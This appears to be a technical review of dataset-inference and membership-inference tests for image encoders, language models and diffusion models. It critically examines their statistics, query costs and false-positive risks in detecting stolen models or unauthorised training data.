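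This did not happen to any of the 20 innocent CIFAR10 encoders, so the effect may be small in practice. But an owner can't look up the right value of a for a new dataset. They could calibrate it by training some encoders with the protected images and some without, which takes much more computation than the test. If they instead tried several values on the suspect and reported the best one, the p-value would no longer be valid.

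### The cost of the shadow encoder

The 293 seconds apparently exclude training the shadow encoder, since Xie and colleagues attribute the time to the number of images the test processes. The default shadow encoder is a ResNet18 trained with SimCLR for 800 passes over its dataset. With two views of each of SVHN's 73,000 training images, that is about 117 million views, and training on a view takes about three times as much arithmetic as encoding it. Although the network and images are small, this training takes more than ten times as much arithmetic as passing 250,000 photographs through a ResNet50.

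The owner trains the shadow encoder only once. If a modern card took 20 seconds for one pass over SVHN, which is a guess, training would take about 4.4 hours. Including that training, the view test would take less total time than a density test on all of ImageNet once the owner had tested two suspects. Compared with the density test at its 2022 settings, it would take 11 suspects to make up the training time. An owner could perhaps avoid the training by downloading a public encoder that had not been trained on their data.

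The test can detect a stolen encoder even when the shadow doesn't match it closely. When Xie and colleagues changed the shadow's batch size, learning rate or weight decay on ImageNette, the p-values rose but stayed at or below about 10⁻³. They did not vary these settings for suspects that weren't stolen, where a badly matched shadow could cause a false accusation.

### Encoders copied through queries

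Every suspect encoder in these experiments was trained directly on images, either the protected ones or others, and none was copied from another encoder. Dataset inference addresses model theft, but Xie and colleagues consider an owner who publishes a dataset for academic use and wants to know whether a company has trained a commercial encoder on it. They note that the density test, although designed for stolen encoders, also applies to this problem. They did not show that their own test can detect stolen encoders.

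The victim encoder gives especially similar vectors to different views of the same training image. A copy learns to reproduce the victim's vectors, so it will inherit some of this similarity if it imitates the victim accurately near those images. But a thief trains the copy on the query images, often by matching several altered views of each image to one answer from the victim, so the copy's vectors should be most similar for views of the query images.

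The density results give a rough guide to how much of the signal would survive in a copy. On ImageNet, the gap for the weakest copy was a little over half the victim's. Xie and colleagues' ImageNet encoders had p-values of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Halving the t statistics would raise these to between about 0.03 and 0.06, so the test would catch some copies and miss others at its default sample size. The owner could draw more images, which takes little effort in this test. Running it on the 12 copies from the 2022 experiments would show how many it catches.

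If the view test did work on copies, its main benefit would be that an owner with a private training set and only query access would reveal up to 1,600 private images to the suspect instead of 200,000. A positive result would still not show how the suspect got its knowledge of the data, and on a public dataset such as ImageNet, the test would flag every encoder trained on it, stolen or not.

### Encoders that fill in missing patches

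The view test fails on a large family of newer encoders, those trained with masked image modelling. This training hides most of an image and has the network predict the hidden part, so it doesn't directly push the encoder to give similar vectors to different crops. Xie and colleagues tested two encoders trained on ImageNet with MAE, one such method, and got p-values of 0.75 and 0.44, even after they added random masking to the altered views.

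The same group then designed a test for masked models in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025). It relies on the idea that the hidden parts of a training image should be easier for a model to reconstruct than those of a new image. The test uses the vectors that the suspect model outputs, because a model offered as a service returns nothing else.

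The owner hides 75 percent of an image's patches and sends the suspect both the masked and the complete image. They then train a decoder, a separate network, to predict the complete image's vectors from the masked image's vectors. The decoder learns from 20,000 protected images. For any other image, the reconstruction difficulty is

R = (sum of squared errors at the hidden positions) / (number of hidden positions).

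The owner measures R on held-out images and on protected images that the decoder has not seen, using 30 samples of 1,024 images each. If the held-out images are harder to reconstruct, a one-sided paired t-test gives a small p-value. As in the density test, the owner needs separate protected images for fitting and for testing.

Xie and colleagues add one more step. They subtract the difficulty on the decoder's training images from both groups and call the result the relative difficulty. In a paired test this makes no difference, since

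(R_held-out − R_decoder) − (R_protected − R_decoder) = R_held-out − R_protected.

They nevertheless report a p-value of 0.03 with the subtraction and 0.10 without it for an encoder trained with the SimMIM method. If both tests compared the same groups in pairs, the p-values should have been identical, so the difference must come from a new random draw or a new decoder, and the verdict on that encoder would depend partly on chance.

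On ImageNet, the test flagged all 14 masked encoders, with p-values from 10⁻⁶ to 0.03. On subsets of 50 and 100 ImageNet classes, it flagged all 12 guilty encoders, while the density test flagged none. The test still worked after fine-tuning on photographs of food and places. The group also applied the same method to masked language models such as BERT.

The controls are better than in the contrastive experiments because the group also checked the 14 ImageNet encoders against three datasets they had not been trained on. The test flagged none of these 42 pairs, but the p-values are suspiciously high. Forty are above 0.9, where a correct test would produce about four. The held-out images in these datasets were evidently easier to reconstruct than the protected ones, for reasons unrelated to training. This error favours innocent suspects here, but it would lead to false accusations in a dataset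 whose held-out images were harder to reconstruct. The group used each dataset's official test set as held-out data, although *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* had warned against this for SVHN and redrawn the split. They also did not test an encoder trained on different images from the same source.

By Xie and colleagues' count, this test uses about 3 percent of ImageNet's training images, but the owner also has to train a new decoder for each suspect and send the suspect two versions of each image. With one fixed mask per image, the default settings take up to 163,000 queries, about two thirds of the density test's 250,000. If the owner draws a new mask in each of the decoder's 50 training passes, the suspect has to process about a million masked images for the decoder alone.

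### Building a signature into the encoder

All these tests look for faint traces that ordinary training leaves by accident. An owner who is still training an encoder can make the traces stronger. *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* (2022) does this for vision transformers by combining a watermark with dataset inference. The owner sets aside a subset of the private data as a secret seed and uses it during training to give the encoder a unique signature. To check a suspect encoder, the owner runs dataset inference on the seed alone. The paper reports that this identifies stolen transformers.

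In the sample-size formula, the number of images needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a signature that raised the gap from 0.04 to 0.4 standard deviations would cut the requirement from 10,700 images per group to 107. An owner with query access would then expose about a hundred private images. The owner would have to choose those images carefully, because a thief who learned which ones formed the seed could try to remove the signature through further training.

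In exchange, the owner gives up the main convenience of dataset inference, because the signature, like other watermarks, must be added during training. Dziedzic and Papernot say it is impractical to retrain or fine-tune large encoders to add a watermark.

The signature must also appear in copies made with few queries. *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* reports that a thief can copy a sentence encoder, which turns text into vectors, with 40 times fewer queries than the victim had training points. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, the same ratio would mean about 32,000 queries. In the 2022 experiments, the density test reliably detected a copy only after the thief had sent 30,000 to 50,000 queries, so 32,000 is near the bottom of that range. A strong signature might still be detectable in such a copy, but the accidental traces would probably be too weak.

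Dziedzic's *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* proposed a watermark for sentence encoders that does not use dataset inference. The owner trains the encoder on secret downstream tasks as well as its normal objective, and later checks whether a suspect encoder can also perform those tasks. *ArmSSL* (2026) proposes a watermark for self-supervised encoders that an owner can check through queries and that is meant to withstand deliberate attacks.

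## 2024 to 2026: dataset inference for language models and image generators

From 2024, much of the new work on dataset inference served people who owned data but had no model of their own. Newspapers, authors and picture agencies were suing AI companies over training data, in cases such as Getty Images v. Stability AI and New York Times v. OpenAI, and wanted to show that a particular model had been trained on their work.

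### From stolen models to used data

An owner whose model was stolen has to argue that the traces of the private training set in the suspect model came from the owner's model or files. A data owner only has to show that the suspect model trained on the data, because the complaint is about that training.

The claim is simpler, but the evidence is harder to get. An author's work is usually public, so a model can pick up traces of it from quotations, reviews and summaries on the web without training on the original. The victim in the 2021 setting also had the whole training set, whereas a novelist has at most a tiny share of a language model's training text and doesn't know which parts of their work, if any, the company used.

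The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats identifying a dataset and identifying a model as separate tasks. Evidence about a dataset comes mostly from how well the suspect model predicts the data, while evidence about a model comes from its weights, its internal representations or its characteristic answers to chosen prompts.

### A test for language models

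A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the three tokens of a phrase get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is the average of 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, or about 1.5. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, but simple texts have a low loss even if the model was not trained on them.

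Many membership scores try to correct for this. Some compare the loss on a text with the loss on a version containing typos or synonyms, or with another model's loss on the same text. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that no single score worked on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms, for instance, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. They therefore combined 52 scores, many of them near-duplicates, in four steps.

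1. Split the suspect texts, which the owner thinks the company used, and the held-out texts into a part A and a part B each.
2. Compute the 52 scores for every text in part A, and fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out ones.
3. Apply the fitted weights to part B, which gives one number per text.
4. Run a one-sided t-test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect texts' average is no lower than the held-out texts' average.

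They tried this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a validation set that the models did not train on. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the test recognised the training texts of all 20 subsets of the Pile, often with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or less. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. Smaller models and models trained on data with duplicate texts removed were harder to test.

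The threshold was 0.1, which is less lenient than it looks. The researchers repeated the test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

If all ten splits have the same p-value, it must be about 0.01 for the combined value to fall to 0.1. The same formula makes the check for false positives less informative. Comparing two halves of each validation set always gave a combined p-value above 0.5, but ten splits with p-values of 0.07 each would also give 0.52. These comparisons used only 500 texts per group, half the usual number. Even taken at face value, no false positives in 20 tries is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14 percent.

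The test also needs the model's loss, which commercial services often withhold, so the scheme relies on an arbitrator with the power to demand it. Two papers from 2025 tried to use only the generated text. *Hey, That's My Data!* fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest, since the change is larger for data the model had trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* proposes another text-only test, but it can fail if the company used less than half of the dataset.

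### A test for image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the developer adds a known amount of noise to an image and the model learns to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction, and it tends to be slightly lower for training images.

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) first showed that this signal is nearly useless for a single image. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of images not used in training, four existing membership attacks correctly identified, on average, between 1 and 2.2 percent of the training images.

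CDI combines these four attacks with three new measurements. The first records the loss at ten noise levels. The second finds the 20% of the image's compressed version that affects the loss most, replaces it with noise and measures how well the model restores it. The third searches for a small change to the noisy image that makes the model's prediction as accurate as possible. A logistic regression turns all the measurements into one score per image. To reduce the number of images needed, the researchers divide them into five parts and score each part with a regression fitted on the other four. A t-test with a threshold of 0.01 then compares the scores of the owner's published images with those of an equal number of unpublished ones. The researchers ran each test on 1,000 random draws and reported the ordinary average of the p-values, which is stricter than the harmonic mean used in 2021.

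The table shows how many published images the owner needs. The last column leaves out the measurements that require the model's weights.

| Model | Training images | Images needed, with weights | Images needed, noise predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, 256 pixels | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| U-ViT, 256 pixels | 1.2 million | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| DiT, 256 pixels | 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |
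| U-ViT, 512 pixels | 1.2 million | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| DiT, 512 pixels | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| U-ViT, no text input | 83,000 (COCO) | 300 | 400 |
| U-ViT, text input | 83,000 | 200 | 200 |
| U-ViT, text input, deeper | 83,000 | 70 | 70 |

A photographer might have 70 suitable images, but the number needed rises with the size of the training set, and the large commercial generators train on far more than 83,000 images. Even the last column assumes that the arbitrator can get a noise prediction at any step, while a typical service returns only the finished picture.

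CDI still worked when more than half of the suspect images were ones the model had never used, and for some models when 80 percent were. This suits an owner who doesn't know which images the company kept, but it also means that a positive result shows only that the model used some of the collection. The researchers' institute went further in its announcement, *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used* (Koltermann, 2025), saying that the technique can prove whether "specific images" were part of a model's training.

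When the researchers tested collections made up entirely of images not used in training, the p-values averaged 0.38 to 0.40 for all eight models. A correct test would average 0.5, so this one may be slightly biased towards finding that images were used. The average doesn't show how often the p-value fell below 0.01. The paper's detection rates "at a 1 percent false positive rate" don't show this either, because the researchers calculated them from a formula that assumes the t-test's false positive rate matches its threshold.

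### When date, topic or source looks like training

Like the encoder test, both tests need held-out data that matches the suspect data. The encoder test used a random split made before training, but a writer who has already published cannot make such a split.

Maini, Jia and colleagues showed that Min-K% separated the texts in the WikiMIA benchmark by date, not by whether a model had trained on them. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia text from before 2023 as training data and later text as unused. The researchers measured success by the probability that a score ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% reached about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but only about 0.5 when the training and unused texts were random samples from the same Wikipedia collection. When they replaced the older training texts with validation texts, Min-K% still reached 0.7, although the model, Pythia,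 had trained on neither group.

Image benchmarks can have the same flaw. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) takes most of the subjects of its "infringed" images from a dataset known to be in the models' training data, and its 1,276 "non-infringed" images from recent uploads to social media and other platforms. A detector that only recognised recent pictures would do well on this benchmark.

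Even a single author's work can be too varied for the 2024 test. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran the test on posts the model had not been trained on, using other unused posts as held-out data. The test gave a false positive every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Yet a classifier trained to tell the two groups of unused posts apart did little better than chance, scoring between 0.52 and 0.59.

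The researchers attribute the failure to differences in topic between posts. The t-test probably made the problem worse, because it treats passages from the same post as independent. If an owner takes 25 passages from each post, and the scores of passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the test assumes. A nominal false positive rate of 5 percent then becomes about 19 percent. If passages from the same post also appear in both part A and part B, the regression can learn a post's topic in one and recognise it in the other.

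A dishonest owner could exploit this weakness to frame a competitor by supplying held-out texts that differ from the published ones, which is easier than altering images.

### The argument that nobody can bound the false positives

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that better held-out data will not fix these tests. A judge needs to know how often the test would flag a company that had not used the data. Measuring this would require training many models on the company's training set without the disputed data. Outsiders don't know what the training set contains and could not afford the training.

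The tests measure how one finished model performs on other texts, which may not show how often the owner would accuse an innocent company. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model never trained on the owner's text, and randomness in training gives it a loss of either 0 or 1 on that text, with equal probability. Its loss on every other unused text is 1. If the owner accuses whenever the loss is below 0.5, checking this rule on the other unused texts produces no false alarms, but the owner accuses an innocent company half the time.

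Pooling many texts weakens this example, since a model is unlikely to do unusually well on a thousand unrelated texts by luck. But one author's texts are related, so a model that happens to suit that author's style or subject will do well on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues describe a kind of test that needs no retraining. Before publishing, the owner draws a marker at random from N candidates, such as a nine-digit number for each article. Later, the owner ranks all N candidates by the suspect model's loss and makes an accusation if the real marker is among the k lowest. At most k candidates can be in that group, so if the model doesn't depend on the draw, the probability of a false accusation is at most k/N.

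Maini, Jia and colleagues had suggested that authors could similarly use unpublished drafts as held-out data. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs in quality from its drafts. More seriously, publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter", because those pages discuss the published books. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had been trained on the novels.

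Membership attacks often flag unused data points that closely resemble training points. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had argued in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that an accused company could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating such mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: random markers that no human reader is likely to notice or repeat, watermarked text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. The owner must add markers and watermarks before publishing the text. Reproduced passages need no preparation, but many models trained on a text will not reproduce it.

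### Writing the held-out data by machine

Zhao and colleagues, who include Maini and Dziedzic, concede that suitable held-out data is rarely available, so they generate it. They cut the author's texts into sequences of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. For each remaining sequence, the fine-tuned model generates a new ending from the beginning. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated ones form the held-out set.

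Endings produced this way were hard to tell from real ones. A classifier scored 0.52, compared with 0.99 for paraphrases by GPT-4 models, which overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". But the original t-test, run on the generated endings, still gave a p-value below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the texts.

They therefore train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones, one that reads only the text and one that also gets the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model never trained on the texts, its scores should add nothing, so a t-test checks whether the second classifier separates the pairs better than the first. They also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated text is usually simpler and has a lower loss, so without this constraint the classifier could treat a higher loss on the real text as a sign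 of training.

On the blogger's posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts the model was trained on and 0.13 for the others. On 16 subsets of the Pile, the training texts had p-values of at most 0.04, and none of the unused texts had a p-value below the 0.05 threshold. However, four of the 16 unused sets came close to the threshold, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper's text gives them all as above 0.1.

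This method accounts for the differences in date and topic, but not for the effects of publishing. A model trained only on plot summaries of a novel would probably predict its real sentences better than invented ones. The suspect model's scores would then improve the second classifier, and the test could falsely indicate that the model was trained on the novel.

### Estimating how much of a dataset a model used

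A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how much of the collection the company took. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) notes that American fair-use law considers the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". But that phrase refers to a portion of a copyrighted work, and each photograph in a collection is usually a separate work, so the share of the collection used doesn't directly answer the legal question.

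An earlier method, DUCI, estimated the share of a dataset used to train a suspect model by training imitations of that model. For an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, training one imitation would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The 2026 method, NU-DUI, takes about 42.5 minutes for 1,000 images.

It treats the suspect set as a mixture of used and unused images. Suppose 20 percent of images known to be unused have membership scores in a certain range, but only 8 percent of the suspect images do. If all the suspect images were unused, about 20 percent of them would have scores in that range. At most 8/20, or 40 percent, of the suspect images can therefore be unused, so the model must have used at least 60 percent of them. The 60 percent estimate is exact if no used images have scores in that range.

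The unused images are again synthetic. An image generator paraphrases each suspect image, and it must belong to a different family from the suspect model. If both were diffusion models, the suspect model would predict the generated images unusually well, and they would look like training images. Łapacz and colleagues also pass the suspect images through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds them, so that both sets of images carry the same artefacts.

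They tested four autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, and one diffusion model. The table gives the average error in the estimated share for one of the four estimators they tried. An error of 0.1 means the estimate is off by ten percentage points on average.

| Suspect model | Real held-out images | Synthetic images | Synthetic, with suspect images autoencoded |
|---|---|---|---|
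| RAR-XL | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| RAR-XXL | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| VAR-24 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| VAR-30 | 0.036 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.219 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that the autoencoding step closes most of the gap to real held-out data. Across all four estimators, the step reduced the average error in only four of 16 comparisons on autoregressive models and increased it in all four on the diffusion model. Errors on the diffusion model ranged from 0.22 to 0.28. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

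Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the model used none of the images because, they argue, existing yes-or-no tests cover it. But those tests need the real held-out data that NU-DUI is meant to replace. Any leftover difference between the synthetic and suspect images makes the estimated share too high, and with unprocessed suspect images, the overestimates were largest when the true share was small. A company that used none of the images could therefore receive a positive estimate.

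### Proving ownership of an image generator

Dubiński and colleagues designed CDI for data owners and said that it does not settle who owns a model. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 2021 question of model ownership, this time for diffusion models. Its method, MiO, again relies on private data. The model's owner sets aside part of the training set as an evidence set, trains on it as usual, and never discloses which images it contains.

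The arbitrator has the weights of the owner's model and the suspect model, and applies two criteria. The first tests the suspect model. For each evidence image, the arbitrator adds noise at 50 random levels, measures how well the suspect model recovers the image, and compares the result with a threshold that only one unused image in a thousand should pass. With 5,000 evidence images, about five should pass if the model wasn't trained on them. If 20 pass, the p-value is below 10⁻⁶. The second criterion, which doesn't involve the suspect model, checks that the owner's model reconstructs the evidence images much better than public models do.

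The threshold of 10⁻⁶ protects an innocent company only if unused images also pass at a rate of one in a thousand on its model. A better generator might reconstruct all images of that kind more accurately. If five unused images in a thousand passed, the expected number of hits would be 25, and the company would be wrongly accused under the first criterion nearly nine times in ten.

On a CIFAR10 model, the per-image threshold recognised 75 percent of the training images, both before and after fine-tuning. This was an easy case, because small models trained from scratch memorise a great deal. The larger models were versions of Stable Diffusion that the researchers had fine-tuned on only 1,000 images, so they were also easy cases.

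The evidence also depends on how the theft happened. If an insider took the training images and trained a new model on them, that model would probably produce many hits, but Jiang and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of theft. They tested a case in which a thief generates 50,000 images with the stolen model and trains a new model on them. None of the evidence images passed the threshold on the new model, and MiO rejected the ownership claim.
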